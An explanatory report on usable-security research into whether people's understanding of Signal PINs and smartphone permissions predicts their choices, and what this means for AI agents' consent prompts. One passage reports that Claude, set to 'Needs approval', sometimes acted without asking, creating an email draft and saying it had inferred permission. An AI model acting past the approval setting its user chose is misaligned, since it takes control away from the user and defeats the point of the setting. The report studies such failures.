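# Do people's beliefs about what a PIN or permission protects predict their choices, and does the pattern hold for AI agents' consent prompts?

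## What it means for a belief about a security control to predict a choice

Usable security is the branch of computer security that studies how people handle the protections on their devices and accounts. Many of these protections are security controls, which are settings or checks that limit access, such as a PIN, an app permission or an approval step. Most controls leave some choice to the user, and researchers in the field have long suspected that people choose badly when they misunderstand what a control is for.

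Suppose a messaging app asks a user to set a PIN. The user already unlocks the phone with a fingerprint, assumes the PIN only locks the app a second time, and types 1234. If the PIN also protects data that the company stores for the user, 1234 was a poor choice, and the mistaken belief looks like the reason. The same person might ask an AI assistant to find a hotel booking and click "Allow" when it requests access to their mail, expecting it to open one message. The permission may cover every message in the account, and perhaps sending mail as well. Bailey, Markert and Aviv (2021), in *I have no idea what they're trying to accomplish*, found that users of the messaging app Signal who could explain its PIN mostly chose stronger PINs than users who could not. Whether a similar pattern holds for requests like the one for mail access is a newer question.

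The assistant here is an AI agent, a language model that chooses its own steps and carries out a task by calling tools. Tools are operations such as reading mail, sending a file or running a command. The message with the "Allow" button is a consent prompt, a request for the user to allow or deny access or an action. For agents, it is also called an approval prompt or a permission prompt. An agent usually gets access to a mail account through OAuth, the standard that lets a user authorize one service to act on an account held at another. The scope of the permission is the range of data and actions it covers. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), which compares 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents, reports that the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT both connect to outside accounts through OAuth.

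A belief predicts a choice if knowing the belief lets you guess the choice more accurately. To say that it predicts a *worse* choice, researchers also need a standard for what is worse. This is fairly easy for PINs, because some are harder to guess than others, but consent prompts have no such scale. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule fails a traveller who wants a specialist booking service to have the details, as well as one who wants nobody to have them. The fairest standard for a consent prompt is probably the person's own wishes, so an approval was bad if they would have refused had they known what it allowed.

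### Folk models

A mental model is a person's working belief about what a system does, which they use to decide how to act on it. In *Mental Models*, a review of the idea's use in security, Volkamer and Renaud trace the term to a 1943 book by the psychologist Kenneth Craik. They also cite Don Norman, who wrote in the 1980s that such models keep changing and need not be accurate, but must work for the person who holds them.

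The best-known application to security is *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (Wash, 2010). Wash interviewed American home computer users and sorted their ideas about threats into eight "folk models", four of viruses and other malware and four of hackers. In one, hackers are criminals who target rich and important people, so anyone who believes it can reasonably conclude that nobody will bother with their own computer. Other users thought that computers caught viruses only in the bad parts of the internet, which they did not visit. Wash used the models to explain why people ignored expert advice. Volkamer and Renaud report that researchers who repeated the study in Germany found the same eight models, with small differences, and three more, including one of viruses as government software.

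Interviews like these show how a person connects a belief to a decision. They are poor at showing how often beliefs and decisions are connected, and people are good at finding reasons for what they already do. In *Too Much Knowledge?*, Wash and Rader (2015) therefore surveyed a large representative sample of American internet users about their beliefs and the precautions they regularly took. People with weakly held beliefs about viruses and hackers were the least likely to report taking precautions. So how firmly someone holds a belief may matter as well as whether it is true. In an earlier paper, *Influencing Mental Models of Security*, they pointed out that even a wrong model sometimes leads to a good decision. For example, a user who wrongly thinks a PIN encrypts every message may well pick a long one.

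In private browsing, a wrong belief did seem to do harm. The mode deletes the local record of a browsing session once the user closes it, but it does not hide the session from websites, employers or internet providers. Abu-Salma and Livshits (2018) interviewed 25 people for *Evaluating the End-User Experience of Private Browsing Mode*. Every participant who used the mode did so while logged in to a personal account, usually Google, because they mistakenly believed that their history would disappear when they left. The belief would explain why they stayed logged in, but all of these users shared it, so there was nobody with the right belief to show whether a better-informed user would have logged out.

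### How researchers measure understanding

Comprehension here means how accurately a person can say what a control or prompt allows, as measured in a study. A weak measure can hide a link between belief and choice or make one appear where none exists.

Researchers usually start with open questions, such as what the PIN is for, and then code the answers into categories. Open questions reveal beliefs that nobody would have thought to put in a quiz, but they also elicit improvised explanations. Volkamer and Renaud report that when one researcher asked people how bank machines worked, their answers mixed old notions with new ones and seemed to change as they spoke. Asking can also distort a person's mental model. Drawings may work better. In one comparison, the quality of people's diagrams predicted how well they could troubleshoot a system, while thinking aloud was a weak predictor.

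A quiz tests everyone against the same standard. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) gave 293 parents of young children the privacy policy of a learning app, then asked six questions about its main terms. Passing required five correct answers. The parents could not look back at the policy during the quiz, so it was partly a memory test, and Ma and colleagues say that a pass does not imply lasting understanding of the whole policy. Someone answering a real consent prompt can see the text while deciding, though it is usually much shorter than a policy.

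In a scenario, the researcher describes a situation and asks what would happen next, such as whether the assistant could delete a message under this permission. This gets closer to the belief as people use it. Scenarios are less trustworthy for finding out what the person *would do*. *Asking for a Friend* (2018), a study of bias in security research, notes that people have trouble predicting their own behaviour and shape their answers to suit whoever they think is listening.

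Self-ratings, in which people score their own understanding, are the weakest of these measures. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a study in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, and then to write step-by-step explanations of four of them. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain the items, and the overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for plain facts or procedures. One likely reason, given in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how it works. This is a serious problem for consent prompts, because everybody knows how to operate an "Allow" button and a high rating may reflect only that. A high rating may also reflect general confidence, and confident people could well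 click faster for reasons unrelated to what they know.

Choices also need to be measured, and here too self-reports are a poor substitute for observed behaviour. *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (2017) compared survey answers from 122 people with six weeks of recorded behaviour on their computers. The two correlated for only a fairly small number of behaviours, mostly tasks that call for a specific, regular action. This weakens the evidence from surveys such as Wash and Rader's, which measure beliefs and precautions with the same questionnaire and so may link beliefs to what people think they do rather than to what they actually do.

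### From prompt to outcome

Understanding is also only one of several steps. A person has to notice the prompt, understand it and decide, and then the decision has to take effect. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor gives designers a longer version of this sequence as a checklist and warns that people skip or repeat steps in practice.

When people don't notice a security cue, it can look as if they didn't understand it. In an eye-tracking study that Cranor cites, most people never looked for the lock icon that marks an encrypted connection in a browser. A consent prompt that blocks the task is harder to miss, but people who see many similar prompts tend to stop reading them, which researchers call habituation.

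People who read a permission prompt may understand the words but miss the risk. *You Probably Don't Need a Permission Prompt*, guidance from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, gives the example of a website that wants to use the fonts on a visitor's computer. Few people would guess from the prompt that the list of fonts helps the site recognise that computer again. Chromium adds that users think about what a permission will let them do, and much less about technical capabilities. Prompts for the camera, microphone, location and notifications work better, in Chromium's view, because people can imagine how a site might abuse them.

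Someone who understands a security control can still make a poor decision about using it. Volkamer and Renaud describe phone owners who knew they ought to lock their phones and did not. Some found a lock excessive when they only wanted to check the weather forecast. Others disliked typing a password in front of friends because it looked as if they had something to hide. Explaining what a screen lock protects would not have changed their decisions much.

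Finally, the system may not carry out the user's choice. For each permission, Claude offers the settings "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". When Michael and Roesner tested it in May and June 2026 with "Needs approval" selected, it sometimes acted without asking, in one case creating an email draft. When asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A user could understand that label, choose it carefully and still get an outcome they had not chosen. A researcher who looked only at outcomes would attribute the failure to the user.

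### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of this subject tend to run together three claims:

- Misunderstanding of security controls is common.
- The people who misunderstand a control are also the people who make worse choices about it.
- Correcting the misunderstanding improves the choices.

A comprehension survey can show that misunderstanding a security control is common. To show that people who misunderstand it also tend to make worse choices, researchers have to compare each person's understanding with that person's choices. To show that correcting the misunderstanding improves choices, they have to change what people understand and see whether their choices change too.

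An invented example shows how far apart these are. Say 200 people connect an assistant to their mail. A quiz shows that 120 of them misread the prompt, and 120 of them grant full access although a narrower option would have done the job. It is tempting to conclude that the misreading led to the over-granting. But the totals would be just the same if 60% of those who misread the prompt granted full access and 60% of those who understood it did so too. Only the matched records can settle it. Suppose they come out like this:

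| People granting full access | Misread the prompt | Understood the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 81 of 90 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Experienced users | 9 of 30 (30%) | 21 of 70 (30%) |
| Everyone | 90 of 120 (75%) | 30 of 80 (37.5%) |

In the bottom row, misreading the prompt predicts the choice well, since people who misread it were twice as likely to grant full access. But within each group, those who misread it granted full access as often as those who didn't. Novices misread the prompt more often and also granted more, perhaps because they accept whatever comes first on the screen. If explaining the prompt changed only what people knew about it, novices would still grant full access 90% of the time.

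Technical skill, the third factor in this example, is the one researchers most often try to account for, but it is a rough measure. *A World Full of Privacy and Security (Mis)conceptions?* (2022), a survey in 12 countries, cites earlier work in which awareness of threats predicted people's privacy precautions better than a technical background did. Skill can also make people less cautious, since experts, as Cranor notes, may second-guess a warning and wrongly decide that the danger is small.

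Motivation similarly affects both knowledge and choice, since someone who cares about privacy is more likely to read about a control and to set it strictly. Effort also affects both, because a person in a hurry skips the explanation and takes the quickest option, which leads to a low quiz score and a loose setting. Someone who has clicked "Allow" on fifty prompts may answer the next one out of habit without reading it, and reading it might not have changed their answer.

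Random assignment deals with most of this, because it spreads skilled, hurried and careful people evenly across the groups. But the explanation also has to work. Ma and colleagues randomly assigned parents to six versions of the privacy policy, some with highlighting, plain-language notes or enforced pauses. With the best version, a timed slide recap, 41.7% of parents passed at the first attempt, which was not significantly better than plain text after correction for the number of comparisons.

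In the three versions of the same experiment that let parents consent whatever their score, 97.3% of those who fell below the pass mark consented. This is strong evidence that people agree to things they have not understood, but much weaker evidence that their lack of understanding caused them to agree. With consent so common, a better test of the cause is whether parents who passed refused more often, though some of them would have had good reason to let their child use the app anyway.

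## Signal PINs: users who could explain the PIN and users who could not

Signal is an encrypted messaging app. It long identified people only by their phone numbers and kept their contacts and settings on the phone itself, so people who lost a phone could lose their Signal contacts with it. To set up an account, a user typed in a code that Signal sent to their number by text message. A criminal could therefore take over an account by SIM swapping, which means getting someone else's phone number attached to a new SIM card and receiving the code there.

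Signal introduced its PIN to deal with both problems. Bailey and colleagues asked each participant what the PIN was for and what kind of PIN they had chosen, so they could link each person's understanding to their choice.

### What the PIN does

When a user sets a PIN, the app feeds it into a key-derivation function, which turns a short secret into a long cryptographic key, called the master key. The app uses the master key to make another key, which encrypts the user's contacts, profile, settings and group memberships. Signal stores the encrypted copy on its servers, and the user can recover it on a new phone by entering the PIN. Signal calls this system Secure Value Recovery.

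Signal also uses the master key for an optional registration lock. The app derives a 32-byte value from the key, and the server stores it. Anyone who tries to register the phone number must enter a PIN that produces the same value, or the server will not send the text message that completes the registration. The lock expires after the account has not contacted the server for seven days, so someone who has forgotten the PIN can eventually register again.

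Users need their Signal PIN only when setting up Signal again, usually on a new device, and anyone who forgets it while they still have access to the app can choose another. Because people easily forget a secret they rarely use, Signal asks them to re-enter it at intervals that grow from 12 hours to two weeks. The PIN does not protect messages or lock the app. A separate setting, Screen Lock, locks the app using the phone's passcode, fingerprint or face recognition.

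Signal's PIN works differently from the PINs people know from bank cards and phone screens, which are a few digits long and used often. A Signal PIN can also contain letters and symbols. Bailey and colleagues suspected that the name itself confused people.

### Who could explain it

All 235 participants used Signal. Some joined unpaid through posts on Reddit and Signal's community forum, or after hearing about the survey from other participants. The others came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The paper's figures for the two groups, 170 unpaid and at least 69 from Prolific, add up to more than 235, so the exact split is unclear. Three quarters of the participants were men, and 64% had studied or worked in IT.

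Before answering any questions about their own PIN, participants explained in their own words how Signal uses PINs. One researcher read all the answers and drew up a list of categories, a second sorted the answers independently, and the two resolved their disagreements. They judged that 132 people (56%) had described the PIN accurately and 103 (44%) had not. The researchers call these groups "enthusiasts" and "casual users", although they sorted people only by this answer, not by how keen they were on Signal.

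Incomplete answers could count as accurate. Of the 132 accurate answers, about half mentioned the backup and a third mentioned encryption, but only 23 mentioned the registration lock. Some of the other 109 respondents may have known about the lock but not thought to mention it, a common problem with open questions. Others may have understood only part of what the PIN does.

Among the 103 who could not explain the PIN, the answers fell mainly into three groups:

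- 57 people (55%) said they did not know, or wrote something that showed no understanding.
- 21 people (20%) thought the PIN protected or backed up their messages.
- 21 people (20%) thought it locked the app.

One participant had guessed that the PIN checked who was using the phone. The participant gave up on this theory after noticing that Signal asked for the PIN only every few weeks and let people skip it, which made no sense for a lock. The reminders did not give the participant a better explanation of what the PIN did.

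Most of these users had hardly any belief about the PIN, rather than a definite false one. The two kinds of false belief could have opposite effects on PIN length, since people who expect to type the PIN often might choose a short one, while people who think it guards their messages might choose a long one. Bailey and colleagues do not report PIN lengths separately for these groups, so their result concerns being able to explain the PIN and cannot be attributed to any particular misconception.

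### Longer PINs

Of the 235 participants, 191 still had a PIN when they took the survey. They reported how many digits, letters and special characters it contained. The table gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets to show how widely people differed.

| Group | People | Total length | Digits | Letters | Special characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could explain the PIN | 106 | 12.7 (9.8) | 6.2 (3.3) | 4.4 (5.1) | 2.2 (4.1) |
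| Could not explain it | 85 | 7.2 (5.7) | 4.9 (2.4) | 1.4 (3.3) | 0.9 (2.4) |
| Mentioned a password manager | 62 | 17.3 (10.2) | 7.0 (3.7) | 6.7 (5.1) | 3.7 (4.7) |
| Did not mention one | 129 | 6.8 (5.3) | 4.9 (2.3) | 1.3 (3.2) | 0.6 (2.2) |

People who could explain the PIN had chosen PINs 5.5 characters longer on average than those who could not. Bailey and colleagues compared the groups using t-tests, which measure a difference between two averages relative to the variation within each group, and corrected the results for running eight tests. The differences in length (t = 4.65, p < 0.001) and letters (t = 4.57, p < 0.001) were very unlikely to be chance. The difference in digits was also significant (t = 2.97, p = 0.026), but the difference in special characters was not quite significant (t = 2.74, p = 0.05).

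Understanding the PIN predicted its length only modestly, and the two groups overlapped a great deal. Among people who could explain the PIN, length averaged 12.7 with a standard deviation of 9.8, so many of them had a short one. A standard conversion of the published t values, which the paper does not make, suggests that being able to explain the PIN accounts for about 10% of the variation in length, while mentioning a password manager accounts for about 32%.

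Length is also an imperfect measure of a good PIN. Signal limits the number of guesses, so an attacker going through its servers gets only a few tries. For this reason, the security company Sophos told readers in *Signal secure messaging can now identify you without a phone number*, when the PIN launched, that a short one was safe. With guesses limited, the main danger is an obvious PIN. At the time of the survey, Signal rejected 1234 and 0000 but accepted birthdays, "abcd" and "password". Adding digits may not help much, because people tend to choose the extra ones predictably. Earlier research cited by Bailey and colleagues found six-digit PINs easier to guess than four-digit ones when the attacker has few attempts.

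However, the guess limit relies on special hardware in Signal's servers, and one participant thought governments could break that hardware. Anyone who broke it could try PINs without limit, and a long random string would then be far safer than seven digits. The longest PINs in the survey belonged to password-manager users, and several participants said their password manager had generated their PIN. The higher average in the first row of the table therefore probably reflects stronger PINs, but nobody measured how hard the PINs were to guess.

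The measurements have other limits. To protect their security, participants described their PINs without revealing them, so the researchers could not check the answers. The sliders for each type of character stopped at 12, so the longest PINs may have been longer than the data show. People who had just explained encryption to a researcher may have been reluctant to admit to a four-digit PIN. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have made their habits sound better than they were, or looked up the PIN's purpose on Signal's website, although the researchers found no answers copied from it.

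### Setting a PIN at all

Users who could explain the PIN were not significantly more likely to set one. Sixteen of the 132 who could explain it declined to set one (12%), as did 17 of the 103 who could not (17%). With only 33 refusals, the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

It was also a poor test because many participants had little choice about setting a PIN. Signal at first required one and later made it optional. Of the 202 people who had set a PIN, 33 said they had been forced to, and others had given in to repeated prompts. Of those who could not explain the PIN, 13 had set one because Signal asked, and 16 could not say why they had. Signal pushed people hard to have a PIN but let them choose its length, which may be why understanding the PIN was linked only to its length.

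The two groups refused the PIN at similar rates but for different reasons. Of the 16 refusers who could explain the PIN, seven objected to storing personal data in the cloud, including one who "had no desire to have any contact data uploaded". Three others distrusted the way Signal derives or manages its keys. These people knew that the PIN would put an encrypted copy of their contacts on a company's servers, and they preferred to do without the backup. Of the 17 refusers who could not explain the PIN, four turned down a protection against account theft because they thought it duplicated their phone's lock.

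Counting every refusal as a bad decision would group people who could explain the PIN with people who could not. Those who could explain it chose well, judged by their own wishes. Some of the others might have chosen differently had they known what the PIN was for. If understanding leads some people to accept a control and others to refuse it, it can affect many individual decisions while the overall rates look the same.

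### The password-manager problem

A password manager is a program that generates passwords, stores them and fills them in. Bailey and colleagues did not ask about password managers, but 62 participants mentioned them when asked how they had chosen their PIN or what they would do if they forgot it. These participants' PINs averaged 17.3 characters, compared with 6.8 for everyone else. That difference is nearly twice as large as the one between people who could explain the PIN and people who could not. Of the 62 participants who mentioned password managers, 52 could also explain the PIN.

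This raises the possibility that managers, and not understanding, produced the longer PINs. The paper does not separate the two, but its published averages allow a rough calculation. Suppose that understanding made no difference whatsoever, so that everyone with a manager had a PIN of 17.3 characters and everyone without one had a PIN of 6.8. Among the 106 people who could explain the PIN, 52 used a manager and 54 did not, so their average would be:

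(52 × 17.3 + 54 × 6.8) ÷ 106 = 11.95 characters

Among the 85 who could not explain it, ten used a manager and 75 did not:

(10 × 17.3 + 75 × 6.8) ÷ 85 = 8.04 characters

The two groups would still differ by about 3.9 characters, roughly 70% of the 5.5-character difference that Bailey and colleagues found. The paper's counts are not entirely consistent, and one table lists 12 manager users, instead of ten, among those who could not explain the PIN. If 12 is correct and the total is still 62, the difference falls to about 3.5 characters.

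The published figures do not show which users account for the remaining 1.6-character difference, so it cannot be confidently attributed to understanding. If the ten password manager users who could not explain the PIN had PINs as long as those of other manager users, then among people without a manager, those who could explain the PIN had PINs a little over two characters longer than those who could not. If those ten averaged only about ten characters, the difference among people without a manager almost disappears, and the remainder depends on those ten participants.

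The calculation's meaning depends on why people used a password manager. One explanation is habit. Many technically minded people store every password in a manager, and would have stored their Signal PIN there whether or not they knew its purpose. They also read blog posts about Signal, so they can explain the PIN. If so, being technically minded leads to both understanding and long PINs, and explaining the PIN to everyone else would do little to make their PINs longer.

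The other explanation is that understanding the PIN makes a password manager attractive. A person who thinks the PIN unlocks Signal will want something short, because looking up a 20-character string each time they open the app would be tedious. A person who knows they will need it only on a new phone can have a program generate it and not bother to remember it. One participant said that a long and complicated PIN was no problem because, unlike the phone's unlock code, it was hardly ever needed. Another kept the PIN in a manager and wrote, "I don't even want to remember it". If most of them reasoned this way, the 3.9 characters are part of the effect of understanding, and removing them would hide the effect the researchers were looking for.

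Both explanations probably hold for some people. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know who already used a password manager before Signal introduced the PIN, which the survey does not show. They could then compare people with the same habits and see whether those who understood the PIN were more likely to store it in the manager. The survey's measure of manager use may also depend on the PIN people chose, because those who stored a long generated PIN in a manager had more reason to mention it than those who stored a short one like 4815.

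IT experience could produce the same pattern. Of the 132 participants who could explain the PIN, 96 (73%) had an IT background, compared with 54 of the other 103 (52%). More of them also came from Reddit and the Signal forum, where people discuss features like this one. The paper does not compare PINs among people with the same background or recruitment source. Participants had also chosen their PINs before the survey tested their understanding, so some may have set a long PIN out of general caution and learned what it did afterwards.

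### Memory as a rival explanation

In the Signal survey, choosing a PIN that was easy to remember was the most common strategy among people who could not explain the PIN (36%) and the second most common, after using a password manager, among those who could (21%). When people were asked why they had settled on that level of security, security came up in 23% of answers from those who could explain the PIN and 24% from those who could not, and about one in six in each group said their PIN was good enough. Both groups seem to have cared about security to a similar degree, but people with managers could use a long PIN without memorising it.

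People interviewed about other PINs ranked ease of remembering above security. *Widely Reused and Shared, Infrequently Updated, and Sometimes Inherited* (Khan, Aviv and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews of about an hour each with 35 people recruited around a Canadian university. They used a total of 140 PINs to protect 231 things, including phones, bank cards, garage doors and bike locks. For each category, they ranked four considerations in choosing a PIN, with 1 as the most important. Ease of remembering had an average rank of 1.52, followed by security at 2.25, ease of typing at 2.83 and the chance to reuse an existing PIN at 3.40.

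Although they ranked reuse last, 28 of the 35 reused PINs, and 18 of those did so across all three categories of digital, financial and physical property. The researchers attribute this to the need to remember PINs. One interviewee used the same PIN for all five of their cards because keeping track of different ones would have been impossible. Stated reasons can therefore mislead, since most of these people relied on reuse even though they did not think of it as something they wanted from a PIN.

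Few participants seem to have been mistaken about what their PINs protected. Everybody knows what a bank card's PIN is for, and the median rating for the importance of security was five out of five in every category. Several understood the risk of reusing a PIN. One had given the garage and alarm code to the children, the dog walker and the cleaner, but only the participant's wife knew that it was also the bank PIN. Seventy-one per cent described occasions when someone might have learned one of their PINs, but fewer than half of these people changed it. Some trusted the person who had seen it, and others did not want the bother of learning a new one.

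If memory explains most of the variation in PINs, short PINs should be common among everyone who relies on memory, including people who know what the PIN does. The Signal figures fit this fairly well. People who did not mention a password manager averaged 6.8 characters, and 54 of them could explain the PIN. Reuse was less common among people who could explain the PIN, but some of them still reused it. Twelve of the 106 who could explain it (11%) also used it to unlock their phone, compared with 14 of the 85 who could not (16%). Twenty-five of the first group (24%) and 28 of the second (33%) used it elsewhere, most often for payment cards.

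Khan and colleagues did not test comprehension, and 35 interviews cannot show how common these habits are. Their account also does not rule out a role for beliefs. How much a PIN burdens the memory depends partly on how often its owner expects to type it from memory, and Signal users who mistook the PIN for an app lock misjudged this. For a bank card, where everyone's expectation is about right, the burden on memory may well explain nearly all of these habits. Signal's PIN is unusual enough for a misunderstanding to add to that burden.

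### Renaming the PIN, and what Signal did instead

Bailey and colleagues proposed calling the PIN an "Account Recovery Password" and telling users that it protects them from account takeover. They expected this to stop people from associating the PIN with phone locks and to let them know that they could use letters. They also suggested that the app steer people towards password managers and reject more of the most common PINs. They acknowledge that they did not test the new name.

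A few words on the screen may not be enough. Signal's prompt already told people, "You won't need your PIN to open the app", but some participants still believed that the PIN locked the app, and others refused one because they thought it would be inconvenient. Some may have seen an earlier version of the prompt, and many had probably not read it.

Even if the new name led to longer PINs, the reason might be habit rather than better understanding. People are used to putting letters in anything called a password, and they might do so here while still assuming that the PIN unlocks the app. A fair test would assign the name at random, as researchers have done with explanations in an experiment on PIN upgrades, and would check both what people understood and what they chose.

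Signal still calls it a PIN. Its help page describes the PIN as a "numeric or alphanumeric code" of any length, and says a password manager can store it. The page also corrects the two main misconceptions found in the survey by explaining that the PIN is neither a screen lock nor a backup of chats. But people have to look for a help page, and those who could explain the PIN in 2021 had often already read Signal's website or blog, so the people who most needed the explanation are probably the least likely to find it.

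Since Bailey and colleagues marked their participants' answers, Signal has added another use for the PIN. People who reinstall the app can now register again with their PIN instead of a texted code, provided that a valid token from their last registration is available. A complete explanation of what the PIN does would now have to include this use.

In September 2025, Signal began offering optional encrypted chat backups, which users unlock with a 64-character recovery key that the app generates on their device, rather than a secret they choose. In the announcement, *Introducing Signal Secure Backups* (2025), jimio advises users to write the key in a notebook or keep it in a password manager, because Signal never receives it and cannot replace it. Markovic reported in *Signal brings encrypted local backups to iOS and desktop, adds cross-platform restore* (2026) that by the end of September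 2026, people could restore encrypted backups on Android, iOS, Windows, macOS and Linux.

Signal has taken a similar approach to accounts without a phone number, which it began testing on Android that month. The app gives each of these accounts its own 32-character ID and 64-character recovery key (Rudra, *Signal Will Let You Sign Up Without a Phone Number*, 2026). Only new accounts can use the option, and a phone number remains the main way to sign up (AboutSignal, *Signal registration without a phone number now available in Android beta*, 2026).

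The generated recovery key is a change from the PIN's launch, when Sophos praised Signal for not making people deal with long recovery codes. A user who doesn't know what the key is for still gets a strong one, so the link that Bailey and colleagues found between understanding and strength cannot arise. But someone who believes that their PIN will restore their messages may not save the recovery key, and would discover the mistake only after losing the phone. Twenty-one of the participants in 2021 thought that the PIN protected or backed up their messages. People who think so today are closer to the truth, since Signal can now back up messages, but restoring them requires the recovery key, not the PIN.

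## Smartphone app permissions: what people understood and what they allowed

People choose a Signal PIN once, but phone apps ask them for permissions repeatedly. A permission lets an app use protected features or data on the phone, such as the camera, contacts or location. Over 30 days, the 1,719 Android users in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) made about 21 permission decisions each. Having so many decisions to study has let researchers test three possible predictors of what people choose: knowing what the permission covers, expecting the request, and seeing a reason for it.

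### From installation lists to runtime prompts

Before installing an app on an early Android phone, the user saw a list of every permission the app requested and could either accept the whole list or give up the app. Android's designers preferred these install-time permissions to frequent prompts, which they expected would teach people to press "OK" without reading. But *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) found that people dismissed the list just as readily. The list also didn't show which feature of the app needed which permission.

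Runtime permission requests appear while someone is using an app, ideally when the app needs the data, and the user can refuse one and still keep the app. iPhones switched to runtime permissions in 2012 and Android in 2015 (Shen, Wei and colleagues, *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, 2021). *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) attributes Android's change to research by Felt and others, which showed that people largely ignored or did not understand the earlier permission lists.

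For years, some apps kept the old system of receiving all their permissions at installation. In 2018, Shen and colleagues collected settings from 4,636 Android users who had installed a permission-checking app, and 61.8% had at least one older app that still used this system. In a separate survey of 180 Android users, 38.3% wrongly thought that such an app would ask again later, so they might accept its list expecting a second chance to refuse. Four in five respondents knew that they could withdraw the permissions afterwards. Yet only one of the nearly 2,900 people in the first group who had one of these older apps had done so. Most of them probably knew about the setting and did not use it.

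### Who read the list, and who understood it

In September 2011, Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users about install-time permissions, recruiting them through advertisements inside apps. When asked what they had looked at before their last download, 17.5% ticked permissions. Each person also saw three permission warnings and selected what each one allowed an app to do. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. Only eight of the 302 people who answered all three questions got them all right. On average, people got 21% of the questions right.

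A month later the researchers watched 25 people install a coupon app on their own phones, without telling them the study was about security. Of the 24 whose attention they could judge, four looked at the permissions list, ten knew about it but did not look, and ten did not know it existed. Participants then explained the permissions of an app they already used, and on average described 39% of them correctly.

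Many of the mistakes were overestimates of what an app could do. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and while 35% of people knew it allowed calls, 32% thought it allowed charges to their credit card. Felt and colleagues point out that someone who believes every app gets dangerous powers has little reason to read the list of permissions. Overestimating the danger could therefore make people careless.

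The laboratory study also allows a small comparison of understanding and choice in the same people. Five participants could describe specific occasions when they had abandoned an installation because of the permissions. One of these five could not explain any permission correctly, and another explained two out of seven. Of the five participants who both noticed permissions and understood them fairly well, two had abandoned an installation (40%), compared with three of the other 20 (15%). The difference is in the expected direction, but chance alone would produce one at least this large about a quarter of the time. That probability is this report's calculation and does not come from Felt and colleagues.

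Concern about privacy was more clearly linked to what people said they did. In the survey, 74% of those whom a short attitude test classed as most protective of their privacy said they had rejected an app over its permissions, compared with 54% of the rest. The most protective group did no better on the quiz. People probably over-reported rejecting apps, since 57% of survey respondents said they had done so but only 20% of the laboratory participants could give details.

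### Whether a request fits its setting

People may judge whether a permission request makes sense without needing to know exactly what the permission covers. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed judging a flow of information by whether it fits the norms of its setting, a theory of privacy she calls contextual integrity. Patients expect their doctor to know about an illness, for example, but would object if the doctor told their employer. Similarly, a weather app that reads the user's location fits its setting, but an alarm clock app that does so probably doesn't.

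*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) applies the theory to phone prompts. If someone is comfortable with an app using certain data in one situation, the phone should not ask again in similar ones, but it should ask when the circumstances change.

If comprehension matters most, two people who receive the same request should tend to answer it differently when only one of them knows what it covers. If what matters most is whether the request fits the setting, as contextual integrity suggests, the same person should answer differently when the same permission comes up in another setting, and knowing its exact scope should make little difference.

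For *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified phones to use as their own for a week. The phones logged every time an app used a permission, 27 million times in all. Three quarters of these uses happened with no visible sign that the app was running, and 60% happened while the screen was off. When an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions, such as reading text messages or location, the phone sometimes took a screenshot.

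At the end of the week, participants looked at their own screenshots and guessed from five options what the app had been accessing. The researchers then told them the answer and asked how much they had expected it and whether they would have blocked it. Participants said they would have blocked 149 of 423 requests (35%), and 30 of the 36 would have blocked at least one. For just over half of the requests they wanted to block, they thought the app did not need the data for what it did. They would have blocked 29% of requests from apps they could see running and 43% of requests from apps in the background.

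Wijesekera and colleagues also compared two predictors of how many requests participants wanted to block. Participants who found the requests more expected wanted to block fewer of them (r = −0.39, p = 0.018). Those who were better at guessing from a screenshot what the app was accessing did not differ significantly from the others in how many they wanted to block (r = −0.17, p = 0.317). With only 36 participants, the true correlation for expectation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.07 and −0.64, so the study cannot show that expectation was the better predictor. Guessing from a screenshot is also a poor test of comprehension, because people could know what a location permission allows and still not guess that a music app was using it.

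Nissenbaum's theory is not quite about expectation, either. People can expect an app to access their private data and still object. About a third of the refusals in the study were because people considered the data too private, whether or not the app needed it.

### What one tap allows

The runtime system bundles related permissions into groups, and one tap allows the whole group. When Shen and colleagues ran their surveys, the Android prompt for the Phone group asked whether an app could "make and manage phone calls". Tapping "Allow" also let the app read the phone's unique ID, which can be used to track the phone's owner. Fewer than a quarter of respondents knew this.

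The researchers showed 359 people four permission prompts each and asked what the app could do if they allowed it. Only 22 people (6.1%) got everything right. On Android, 80.5% were right about the location permission but only 8.3% about contacts, partly because few people realised that an app with access to contacts could also read the email address of their Google account.

In a second survey, Shen and colleagues asked 600 Android users and 600 iPhone users whether they would allow requests from three invented apps. Participants answered the questions about scope only after deciding, so those questions could not influence their choices. The table shows the share of people who allowed each request.

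| Invented app and what it wanted | Android, understood the scope | Android, did not | iPhone, understood the scope | iPhone, did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant finder, contacts | 51.3% | 47.1% | 42.1% | 44.3% |
| Ride-sharing app, calendar | 58.4% | 66.0% | 56.2% | 66.4% |
| Energy-bill app, location | 73.7% | 82.7% | 74.3% | 79.8% |

In five of the six comparisons, people who understood the permission allowed it less often, by 2 to 10 percentage points. Shen and colleagues report three of these differences as statistically significant: the calendar request on both systems and the location request on Android.

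The evidence is weaker than the published p-values suggest. Several are too small for a two-sided test on 600 people, so they seem to come from one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. Doubling them to get two-sided values leaves two of the six below 0.05, and neither would stay below that threshold after a strict correction for six comparisons. Even a well-established difference might have another cause, since people who read survey questions carefully may also be more careful with permissions.

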